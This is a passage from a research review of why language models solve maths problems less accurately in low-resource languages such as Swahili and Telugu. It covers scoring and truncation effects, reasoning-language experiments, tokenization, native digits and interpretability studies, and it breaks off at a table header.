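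Their scores also depend heavily on whether a model finished its answer. Hämmerl and colleagues set a limit of about 2,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768, and Qwen3-4B used an average of 2,588 on the easiest problems. People who checked a sample of DeepSeek V3.2's output in the additional languages found that the model had finished reasoning on 88% of the easiest problems, but only 22% of the medium ones and 1% of the hardest.

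Strict scoring adds to the problem. One Ukrainian question is how long a ship takes to return at 6 miles an hour after travelling out at 10 miles an hour from 1 p.m. to 4 p.m. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly worked out 30 ÷ 6 = 5 and put "5 годин" (5 hours) in the answer box, but the scoring program marked it wrong because it didn't match "5". In the additional languages, the checkers judged 46% of the model's easiest-level answers marked wrong to be essentially correct. These scoring errors would weaken any relationship between reading ability and maths scores.

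A broader comparison supports a link between translation and maths, though a weaker one than Kang and colleagues found. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, compared 14 models' translations with their scores on nine tests. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model that they report on in detail, the median correlation between translation scores and test scores, across several ways of scoring translations, was 0.87 for commonsense reasoning and 0.83 for reading comprehension, but only 0.72 for the maths problems in MGSM.

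The maths result is uncertain because MGSM has only ten languages besides English. With so few, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.93. The correlation also varies with the automatic measure used to score translations, from about 0.64 with one to 0.81 with another.

Issaka and colleagues also tested different skills from those Kang and colleagues tested. Their models translated from English into the other language, which requires writing that language well. Solving a maths problem requires reading the language, and a model may understand Swahili that it could not write. Issaka and colleagues also had the models answer the maths problems directly, without reasoning steps, so a model could understand a question and still fail because it had to do several calculations at once.

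The results suggest that reading a language is necessary but not sufficient for solving problems in it. Reading was by far the main obstacle for Qwen3-4B in Swahili, so better translation closed most of the gap. It closed about half of the gap for gpt-oss-20b. Better translation would do little for a model that reads the language well but runs out of tokens or can't do the maths.

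## Reasoning in a low-resource language

The models in Kang and colleagues' experiments reasoned in English, so the experiments didn't show how well they could reason in Swahili. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, tested this by keeping the question in English and making the model reason in another language. Because the question is in English, a drop in accuracy can't be due to misreading a Swahili question.

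### English questions, Swahili reasoning

To control the reasoning language, Zhang and colleagues wrote the instructions in the target language and supplied the opening words of the reasoning trace. For Swahili these were "Nitaanza kufikiri kwa Kiswahili. Kwanza," which means "I will start thinking in Swahili. First,". The model usually continued in the same language. On PolyMath's medium-level problems, a language-identification program detected the target language in 96.8% of Qwen3-4B's Swahili traces and all of its Telugu ones.

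Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% of those problems when both the question and the reasoning were in English. When it reasoned about the same English questions in French, Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, it averaged 44.5%. In Swahili and Telugu it averaged 2.0%, solving five of the 125 problems in Telugu and none in Swahili. When the questions were in Swahili or Telugu and the reasoning was in English, it averaged 29.2%. At this level, reasoning in Swahili or Telugu lowered accuracy more than reading the questions in those languages did.

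Larger models had the same difficulty. Qwen3-8B averaged 13.2% when it reasoned in Swahili and Telugu. A 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output solved 50.4% of the problems in English but averaged only 12.8% in those two languages.

### Mapping the steps of a solution

These scores don't show how the reasoning went wrong. To find out, Zhang and colleagues developed the Directed Acyclic Trace Graph (DATG), a map of the steps a solution needs. Each step is a quantity, equation or result, with arrows to the later steps that rely on it. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

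Qwen3.6-Plus, a newer Alibaba model, wrote five English solutions to each problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned each solution into a graph. GPT-5.4 then compared the trace with all five graphs and decided whether it established each step correctly, attempted it, got it wrong or left it out. The researchers kept the scores for the best-matching graph, so that a model would not lose marks for taking a different valid route. They used three measures:

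$$\text{Committed Anchor Recall (CAR)} = \frac{\text{steps established correctly}}{\text{all steps in the graph}}$$

$$\text{Path Monotonic Fidelity (PMF)} = \frac{\text{arrows joining two correct steps in a valid order}}{\text{all arrows in the graph}}$$

$$\text{Harmful Action Rate (HAR)} = \frac{\text{harmful moves}}{\text{all moves that GPT-5.4 could judge}}$$

A move is harmful if, for example, it contradicts an earlier result, uses the wrong quantity, contains an arithmetic error or repeats itself pointlessly. Mistakes corrected later in the trace don't count.

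In one problem, someone places a quarter of 1,000 items, and the next step is to take a third of the remainder. The Swahili trace correctly worked out that a quarter of 1,000 is 250, but never subtracted this to get the remaining 750. It then took a third of 250. Here is a simplified graph for such a problem, assuming that the question asks how many items are left at the end:

| Step | Relies on steps | Swahili trace |
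|---|---|---|
| 1. Total = 1,000 | – | Correct |
| 2. 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 | 1 | Correct |
| 3. 1,000 − 250 = 750 | 1 and 2 | Missing |
| 4. 750 ÷ 3 = 250 | 3 | Wrong, because it divides 250 by 3 |
| 5. 750 − 250 = 500 | 3 and 4 | Wrong |

One missing subtraction affects all three measures. The trace establishes two of the five steps, so its CAR is 0.40. Only one of the graph's six arrows, from step 1 to step 2, joins two correct steps, so the PMF is 1/6, or about 0.17. If GPT-5.4 judged three moves (the correct division, the wrong division and a final calculation that used the wrong division's result), the HAR would be 2/3.

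The table gives Qwen3-4B's scores on English questions at PolyMath's low and medium levels:

| Reasoning language | CAR, low | CAR, medium | PMF, low | PMF, medium | HAR, low | HAR, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Bengali | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Telugu | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
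| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

On medium problems in Swahili, the model established about one required step in eight, and more than two-thirds of its judged moves were harmful. Qwen3-8B did better, establishing 28% of required steps (CAR) with 50% of its judged moves harmful (HAR), but this was far worse than its English scores of 78% and 4%.

Because one language model was judging another, two people checked 240 of the results in French, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. GPT-5.4's CAR and PMF scores closely matched theirs, including in Swahili. They agreed that 146 of the 162 moves GPT-5.4 had marked as harmful were harmful, though in French they agreed on only about two-thirds. This comparison measures how often GPT-5.4 wrongly marked a move as harmful, but not how many harmful moves it missed.

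### Restarting traces that loop

Some traces fail because the model gets stuck. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model works out in Swahili that 9 eggs remain each day, then writes "Mayai yaliyobaki ni 9" ("The remaining eggs are 9") over and over instead of multiplying by seven days.

Their method, Loop-Retry, looks for this a quarter of the way to the token limit, which is after 2,048 tokens on medium problems. If the last 256 tokens are repetitive and the recent text contains no new mathematics, a program discards the trace and the model starts again, with up to five attempts in all. In a variant called Formula-Retry, the model first writes a short plan in English with the results left blank, such as "16 − 3 − 4 = ?", and then reasons in Swahili or Telugu. The table compares these methods with two simpler ones on medium problems:

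| Method | Swahili | Telugu | Average | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4.8% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.77 million |
| Loop-Retry | 35.2% | 8.8% | 22.0% | 1.81 million |
| Formula-Retry | 18.4% | 9.6% | 14.0% | 1.94 million |
| Second attempt at every problem | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 1.82 million |
| Stronger penalty for repetition | 9.6% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.62 million |

The starting average is 6.4%, not 2.0%, because it comes from separate runs.

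Loop-Retry closed about 60% of the gap between Qwen3-4B's Swahili score and its 53.6% when reasoning in English. The model could evidently do much of this mathematics in Swahili when it didn't get stuck. Loop-Retry's advantage over a single second attempt may come partly from allowing up to five attempts, although it averaged 1.9, slightly fewer than the single-retry method.

In Telugu, Loop-Retry added only one correct answer. Either the new attempts failed too, or most Telugu traces were failing for other reasons. Restarting can't help when a trace is fluent but mathematically wrong.

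On low-level problems, Formula-Retry worked best, raising the average for the two languages from 55.2% to 81.2%, compared with 74.4% for Loop-Retry. However, Formula-Retry is a less pure test of reasoning in Swahili because the model plans in English.

### How much of the collapse is truncation?

Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on PolyMath's medium problems in English, but it solved 74.7% of them, not 53.6%. Their token limit was four times as high:

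| PolyMath level | Limit, Zhang and colleagues | English score | Limit, Kang and colleagues | English score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,096 | 92.8% | 32,768 | 96.5% | 3.7 points |
| Medium | 8,192 | 53.6% | 32,768 | 74.7% | 21.1 points |
| High | 16,384 | 41.6% | 32,768 | 53.9% | 12.3 points |

The prompts also differed, but truncation is probably the main reason for the difference. Low-level problems rarely need more than 4,096 tokens, so the lower limit has little effect there. It affects results most at the medium level, where the problems are much harder but the limit is only twice as high.

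Zhang and colleagues' results contain another sign of truncation. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in English about French questions, it solved 36.8% of the medium problems and 39.2% of the high-level ones. With Chinese questions, the scores were 31.2% and 43.2%. A model shouldn't do better on harder problems, but this one had twice as many tokens for the high-level problems as for the medium ones.

Truncation must have affected the Swahili and Telugu traces as well. Without retries, the model generated about 7,100 tokens per problem in these languages, so many traces must have reached the limit of 8,192 or come close. But a higher limit wouldn't necessarily have produced an answer. Loop-Retry restarted at least one attempt on 50.4% of the problems, so a large share of the traces were already repeating themselves after 2,048 tokens.

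The low-level problems better show how much harder it is for the model to reason in Swahili, because truncation has little effect on its English score there. Qwen3-4B solved 92.8% of these problems when it reasoned in English and 52.8% when it reasoned in Swahili, a loss of 40 points. The near-zero scores on medium problems come from weaker reasoning, loops and too few tokens together. Repeating the test with a limit of 32,768 tokens would help separate these causes.

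### Reconciling the two explanations

Kang and colleagues concluded that misreading the question causes most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse when models reason in Swahili, even if the question is in English. These findings are compatible because the models in Kang's study reasoned in English, so failures of reasoning in Swahili couldn't appear.

Zhang and colleagues' scores also show that both problems are real, and that their relative size depends on the difficulty of the mathematics:

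| Model and level | Other language | English throughout | Question in other language, English reasoning | English question, reasoning in other language | Other language throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, low | Swahili | 92.8% | 24.0% | 52.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, medium | Swahili | 53.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, low | Swahili | 94.4% | 64.8% | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, medium | Swahili | 53.6% | 35.2% | 16.0% | 5.6% |
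| Qwen3-4B, low | Telugu | 92.8% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, medium | Telugu | 53.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

On low-level problems, changing the question to Swahili lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 68.8 points, while changing the reasoning to Swahili lowered it by 40.0. This agrees with Kang and colleagues, whose Swahili score for the same model and problems was 29.3%. On medium problems, changing the question lowered the score by 28.0 points and changing the reasoning lowered it by 53.6. Primary-school problems are mostly text and take only a few steps, so misreading is the greater risk. Harder problems contain more formulas and need longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

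Lim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, provide independent evidence of this pattern. They had Qwen2.5 models reason in Swahili, first about the Swahili questions and then about English versions from Google Translate. The table also gives the models' scores when they reasoned in Chinese about the English versions:

| Model | Test | Swahili question, Swahili reasoning | English question, Swahili reasoning | English question, Chinese reasoning |
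|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MGSM | 16.0% | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 14.2% | 24.4% | 56.0% |
| 72B | MGSM | 68.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 72B | MATH-500 | 46.3% | 56.3% | 62.2% |

Translating the question into English raised the 7B model's Swahili score by 47.1 points on primary-school problems but by only 10.2 on competition problems. The 72B model reasoned almost as well in Swahili as in Chinese when the question was in English, so a larger model may overcome much of the difficulty of reasoning in Swahili. However, these scores count only responses in the requested language, so they would be too high if a model tended to switch to English when it struggled in Swahili.

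### An outline in English

Lim and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether part of the reasoning should be in English. They had models write a short outline, or skeleton, before solving each problem. The skeleton averaged about 120 tokens and described the structure of the problem, but not the answer or how to find it.

An English outline raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on MGSM across 19 low-resource languages from 34.0% to 36.4%. Translating the questions into English instead raised it by 24.1 points, to 58.1%, and adding an English outline to the translated questions raised it by another 2.0 points. Most of the difficulty on these easy problems was again in understanding the question.

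For the untranslated questions, Lim and colleagues found that the outline's benefit was statistically significant across all 19 languages combined, but only in Kazakh and Uyghur when they tested each language separately. Outlines in Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Korean or Thai did slightly worse on average than English ones. There were exceptions, such as Thai outlines for Lao problems, but some weren't consistent. In Maltese, Russian outlines beat English ones by 8.6 points when the model answered once, but did 0.2 points worse when it answered five times with some randomness.

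### Errors in translation

Saji and colleagues studied the errors that QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, made on MGSM when reasoning in English. They had GPT-4o-mini judge which errors came from mistranslating the question. By this estimate, mistranslation caused 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones.

Some researchers argue that a model could probably avoid translation errors by reasoning in the language of the question. This is doubtful for Swahili, because a model that can't translate a sentence may not understand it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three Qwen3 models on Swahili and Telugu questions, reasoning in the question's language never did better than reasoning in English. Qwen3-8B solved 64.8% of the low-level Swahili problems when reasoning in English and 23.2% when reasoning in Swahili.

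Avoiding translation may help more in languages the model knows well. On medium-level problems in French, Qwen3-8B scored 47.2% reasoning in French and 34.4% reasoning in English. But English was ahead again on high-level problems, by 39.2% to 33.6%, so the token limit may have distorted the medium-level result.

Saji and colleagues also found that reasoning in English was generally more accurate across several models. The advantage was larger for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, and larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, than on MGSM. When reasoning in English, QwQ-32B more often checked its work, set smaller goals, abandoned failing approaches and worked backwards from the desired result. These behaviours may help it reach the right answer, but the comparison can't show that they cause the difference in accuracy.

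### Does longer reasoning help in every language?

Researchers have disagreed about whether giving a model more tokens to reason with helps outside English. Son and colleagues tested this with a 1.5B-parameter model on AIME competition problems in 55 languages. If the model's reasoning was about to exceed a token limit, they cut it off and asked for an answer. If it ended early, they added "Wait..." to make the model continue. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens improved the English score by 20 points, or six of the 30 problems, but the other languages gained only 1.94 points on average.

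*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes that this is a general weakness. It tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, each fine-tuned on 1,000 English reasoning traces, on the ten non-English languages of MGSM. Raising the token limit from 500 to 8,000 improved the 14B model's average score by 9.4 points, but the 1.5B model's by only 1.8. The paper found consistent benefits in models of 3B parameters or more, and attributed the earlier result to the small size of Son and colleagues' model.

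The two studies agree about 1.5B models, and Son and colleagues acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently. But the later study used primary-school problems, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning helps with competition problems in every language. Part of the 14B model's gain probably came from being able to finish its reasoning, since its traces averaged about 1,900 tokens at the higher limit. When the researchers added "Wait" to make the model continue, its average across all 11 languages rose by only 0.1 points, to 81.0%.

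Longer reasoning also left most of the language gap in place. The original 14B Qwen2.5 model solved 82.0% of the problems in English and 40.4% in Swahili. After fine-tuning, and with plenty of tokens to reason with, it solved 92.4% and 57.2%, so the gap shrank only from 41.6 to 35.2 percentage points.

The traces suggest how extra tokens might help a model interpret the question. The fine-tuned models reasoned mostly in English but often quoted phrases from the question and worked out what they meant. In a Japanese problem about making a robe, the model quoted the phrase for "half of that", took "that" to mean the blue fibre, and correctly got 2 + 1 = 3 rolls. This works only if the model has learned enough of the language to interpret the phrase. When the researchers forced the models to reason in other languages, the models did better and used fewer tokens in high-resource languages than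 in low-resource ones.

### How training pulls reasoning towards English

Reinforcement learning can make a model switch to English even if its developers never ask for it. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write several responses to each problem and compares their rewards. In simplified form, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

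$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four responses in Ukrainian and four in English to a Ukrainian problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If one Ukrainian response and three English ones are correct, the average reward is 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. The English responses then have a total advantage of 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, and the Ukrainian ones have −1. Training therefore favours English, even though the reward doesn't depend on the language of the response.

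*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows this happening in practice. Its researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K's training problems into five languages and trained small models on one language at a time. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K problems in the training language, and the share of words in that language, before and after training:

| Model | Training language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
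|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

Llama switched to English when trained in Ukrainian, and Qwen did so when trained in Thai. Qwen improved far more in Thai than in Ukrainian. Llama improved about equally in both, so a model can get better at maths without switching to English. OLMo 2 1B, which was pretrained mostly in English, switched in all five languages.

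Training on harder problems can make a model switch away from reasoning in the low-resource language. After training on Korean GSM8K problems alone, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder Korean problems, the share fell to 14.5%, while its accuracy on MATH-500 in Korean rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, which suggest that English has a larger advantage when the reasoning is longer.

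Developers can counter this switch by also rewarding the model for staying in the right language. For Llama in Ukrainian, such a reward almost completely prevented the switch but reduced the gain in accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) rewards both language consistency and reasoning that matches an English trace.

The loss in performance may be small in many cases. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a larger study of nine models and 11 training languages, found that models rewarded for reasoning in other languages performed only slightly worse on average than those rewarded for reasoning in English. But for some combinations of model and language, performance became much worse on other tasks or in languages outside the training data, so developers can't rely on the average.

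### Why pupils and auditors need readable steps

A pupil who got a problem wrong needs steps they can follow, though one who only wants to check an answer may not care what language the model reasoned in. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani, in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, call interpretability "a functional requirement" for a system meant to support learning. In their tests, Qwen3-32B with reasoning steps and a majority vote over five attempts solved 87.5% of GSM8K problems in English but 51.5% in Luxembourgish. A single attempt also took longer in Luxembourgish, at 7.6 seconds compared with 5.7 in English. The researchers didn't test the system with pupils.

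Auditors, who check how a model reached its answers, need to find the step where it went wrong. If they can't read English, they have to rely on a translation of the model's English reasoning, and the translation may add mistakes. An explanation the model writes afterwards in Swahili may also leave out an error in the English reasoning.

A model that reasons in English may not explain its answer in the language requested. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason in English and then explain its answer in Swahili or Telugu. It solved 48.0% of the medium problems when asked for Swahili and 46.4% when asked for Telugu, close to its English score of 53.6%. But it kept to the requested language in only 29.6% of responses for Swahili and 21.6% for Telugu.

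## Tokenization and representations inside the model

Language models process text as tokens rather than words, and a Telugu question usually contains many more tokens than the same question in English. This could make Telugu harder to read and reason in, even for a model trained on a lot of Telugu text. Alternatively, a model may have the mathematical ability it needs, but a question in Telugu or Swahili may not fully activate it. Testing this second explanation requires looking at what happens inside the model.

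### How a tokenizer splits text

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, as Ahia, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023). It starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into one new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens, while most Telugu words remain split into several tokens.

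The phrase "three times" takes 11 bytes in English, *mara tatu* takes 9 in Swahili, and మూడు రెట్లు takes 31 in Telugu. An English-heavy tokenizer typically has single tokens for "three" and "times", so the English phrase needs two tokens. A tokenizer that had learned no Telugu merges would need 31 tokens for the Telugu phrase, and real tokenizers need somewhere between 2 and 31.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" into 13 tokens, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens for Telugu as for languages in the Latin alphabet, which would be about 65 for a sentence of this length. Hugging Face's *LLM Tokenizers in Multiple Languages* reports that some Amharic sentences need ten times as many tokens as in English, which would be about 130.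 Swahili probably needs far fewer because it uses the Latin alphabet, and Ahia and colleagues found that low-resource languages in that alphabet were split less than better-resourced languages in other scripts.

These ratios come from older tokenizers. OpenAI has since doubled its vocabulary to about 200,000 tokens. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that the larger vocabulary needs 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and 1.82 times as many for Marathi. One of the paper's own tokenizers reduces these figures to 1.15 and 1.20. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a redesigned tokenizer that cuts Telugu from 3.96 to 2.37 tokens per word.

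Training a tokenizer on more balanced text doesn't completely remove the differences in token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on equal amounts of matching text in different scripts, and some scripts still needed more tokens than others at every vocabulary size they tried, up to 50,000.

### Tokens per word and accuracy

*The Token Tax* found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. On its elementary maths questions, which were in 16 African languages, all ten models showed this trend, but it was statistically significant for only three after a correction for the number of tests. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the steepest decline, losing 12.5 percentage points for each extra token per word. GPT-4o lost 8.9 points, but with so few languages a slope that steep could easily be chance. One of the three significant results is for Aya 23, which averaged 25.8% in the African languages,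 close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The correlation between tokens per word and accuracy was weaker in maths than in some other subjects. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it was −0.30 in maths and −0.69 in microeconomics. Perhaps the numerals and symbols in a maths question help a model that has trouble with the words around them.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) points out that tokens per word is also a coarse measure for languages that build long words from many parts, and is undefined for scripts without spaces, such as Thai. A Telugu word can express what takes several words in English, so some of its extra tokens carry extra meaning. Comparing token counts for translations of the same sentence is fairer.

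*The Token Tax* doesn't separate tokenization from data exposure, but a study outside maths tries to. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how closely an internal pattern linked to a model's role as an assistant matched the English pattern in other languages. The match was much weaker in languages with more tokens per character. But a language's share of the web still predicted the match after the researchers controlled for tokenization, so tokenization alone didn't explain the differences.

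Earlier experiments also make tokenization an unlikely main cause. Swahili almost certainly needs fewer tokens than Telugu, yet Qwen3-4B did far worse in Swahili on Kang and colleagues' primary-school problems. Extra tokens matter more directly when a length limit cuts off an answer. They also make a model more expensive to use, since developers usually charge by the token.

### Native digits and number words

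MGSM uses only the digits 0 to 9, so it can't test how models handle native digits. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *1,729 vs. १७२९* by writing 336 arithmetic expressions in 20 other sets of digits, leaving the instructions and the name of the operation in English. The average fall in accuracy ranged from 66% to 87% across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

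The models could usually read the digits. In a separate test, all four correctly converted every Bengali and Telugu number into ordinary numerals. They had much more trouble calculating with the digits in one step. Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference, but a list matching each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped more than anything else the researchers tried.

Reddy and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the script from that of the number of tokens per digit, and found that both lowered accuracy but the script had a much larger effect. Each extra token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.198} \approx 0.82$. Writing the numbers in Telugu digits multiplied the odds by $e^{-2.794} \approx 0.06$, with tokens per digit held constant. If a model got 90% right with ordinary numerals, one extra token per digit would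 lower this to about 88%, while Telugu digits would lower it to about 36%. The script effect probably reflects how rarely Telugu digits appear in training text.

Real word problems may be less difficult than this test suggests, because models did much better when the whole prompt was in a language that uses those digits, as it would be in a Bangladeshi textbook. But a word problem also requires the model to work out which calculation to do.

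Standard numerals don't help when a problem writes its numbers as words. In the problem about Janet's ducks, she eats "three" eggs and bakes with "four", which a Swahili version may translate as *tatu* and *nne*. A model that doesn't recognise *nne* has no numeral to use instead. The same is true of *nusu* ("half"), which changes the calculation. Benchmarks rarely score such problems separately, so it is hard to say how many errors these words cause.

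### Does each language have its own maths parameters?

Experiments on a model's internal workings require access to its parameters, so researchers use open models. The models in the following studies have 1 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies includes a language as hard for models as Twi.

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for the parameters that matter for maths in English, German, French and Hindi. They used two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 4B. Each parameter multiplies an incoming signal, so they scored it by its size times the strength of that signal, added up over many examples:

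$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^k \rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the parameter and $X_j^k$ is the signal it receives during example $k$. The researchers scored every parameter once on GSM8K problems and once on ordinary text, such as reading-comprehension questions. They took the same proportion of top-scoring parameters from each set of scores, then kept those that were selected only for maths.

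English had the most maths-specific parameters, followed by German and French, and Hindi had the fewest. Accuracy followed roughly the same order. The 1B Llama solved 34.0% of the problems in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi.

Both lists are the same length in every language, so a small maths-specific set for Hindi means only that the two lists overlap more. It doesn't show that the model has fewer parameters for doing maths in Hindi. Hindi maths problems may rely heavily on the parameters that process any Hindi text, perhaps because more of the model's processing goes into reading Hindi.

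To measure how much two languages share, Shomali and colleagues divided the number of parameters in both sets by the number in either. If $E$ is the English set and $H$ the Hindi one, then:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|E \cup H|}$$

The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and well above chance in all but the first and last few. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the total, would have an overlap of only about 0.005. This fits the model-merging experiment, in which the most useful maths training was also in the middle layers.

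The maths-specific parameters for Hindi overlapped less with those for English than with those for German or French. Shomali and colleagues suggest that languages other than English may share a region of their own, but differences in the sizes of the sets could also explain this. For example, if English had 100 maths-specific parameters, German 50 and Hindi 40, and all the Hindi ones were also in the other two sets, the overlap would be 0.4 (40/100) with English and 0.8 (40/50) with German.

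So far this is only correlation, since a parameter can receive a strong signal without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, the researchers set the selected parameters to zero. In the 1B Llama, zeroing the selected parameters from the top 0.1% reduced the score on the English problems by 81.5% and on the Hindi problems by 75.9%, while reading comprehension fell by less than 4% in both languages. The parameters matter for maths, but each language seems to have been tested with its own set, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the English set would damage Hindi maths.

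Zeroing parameters can also change a score for reasons unrelated to maths. Zeroing about 16,000 parameters in Qwen3 4B raised its English score by 19.3%, mainly because the model followed the required answer format more often and finished more of its answers. The tests used only 200 problems per language, with machine translations for the other three languages. Hindi is in Joshi class 4, so the results may not apply to languages with much less data.

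### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

A model can sometimes give the right answer before it has written out the steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this latent reasoning in MGSM's 11 languages in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They used three Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, and had them reason in the language of the question. They then cut off each reasoning trace at 10% intervals and asked the model for an answer.

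An early correct answer isn't evidence of hidden reasoning if the model has already written it in the trace. The researchers therefore discounted those cases. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy after a fraction $r$ of the trace, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that had already appeared, then:

$$\text{latent reasoning score} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,(1 - g(r))\,dr$$

The table gives this score for the 32B model, with its average accuracy over all the cut-off points. The last column, the first score divided by the second, is the share of correct answers that the model gave before writing them in the trace:

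| Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score | Share not yet written |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Bengali | 0.61 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |

When the model solved a Swahili problem, it was at least as likely as in English to have found the answer before writing it (last column). Its Swahili score is lower because it solved fewer problems at every stage, which could result from misreading them. This may be a simpler explanation than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that latent reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages.

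Some early answers also come from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without any reasoning trace and changed one number in each. The 7B model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 31% of the English problems and 52% of the Swahili ones. For the 32B model, the figures were 32% and 37%. These figures slightly overstate memorisation, because about a tenth of the changes left the answer the same. On competition problems, they found almost no sign of hidden reasoning in any language.

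Liu and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They converted each layer's activations into a ranking of possible next tokens and tracked the position of the correct answer, which moved up the ranking in much the same way in every language. Activations in high-resource languages were closer to those for the same problem in English than activations in low-resource languages were. They describe this as an English-centred path.

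For German, the similarity to English activations was high whether or not the model solved the problem. For Thai, it was higher on the problems the model solved, and for Swahili it was lower on both solved and unsolved problems. The model could therefore solve some Swahili problems without closely matching its English activations. The comparison can't show whether increasing the similarity would help, because understanding a question well might produce both a correct answer and English-like activations.

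### Adding features from English reasoning

Researchers can test cause and effect by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. Song and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to an idea such as quantity or equality.

They took problems that Gemma 2 9B solved in English but not in, say, Korean, and recorded the strongest feature at each token of the two traces. They kept features that appeared in the successful English traces but never in the failed Korean ones. They then dropped the most common half, which often reflected general writing patterns, and the rarest tenth. While the model answered Korean questions, they added the remaining features to its activations in one middle layer, in proportion to how much stronger each was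 in English:

$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_{f} \left(\bar{z}_f^{\,\text{English}} - \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{Korean}}\right) d_f$$

Here $\bar{z}_f$ is the average strength of feature $f$ in correct traces, $d_f$ is its direction in the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. This method, called steering, requires no further training or translation.

On MGSM, steering raised Gemma's Swahili score from 75.6% to 79.2%. The English score was 89.6%, so steering closed 3.6 points of the 14.0-point gap, or 26%. For each combination of test and reference language (English or Spanish), steering closed 25% to 33% of the gap on average across three languages. The model kept writing in the language of the question, so it wasn't switching to English.

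Song and colleagues ran several controls on competition problems from MATH-500. They added random features, subtracted the chosen ones, and suppressed features while the model answered in English, where it normally scored 56.9%. In the last two rows, the column shows which language the researchers had used to choose the features:

| Change to the activations | Questions in | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
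|---|---|---|---|---|
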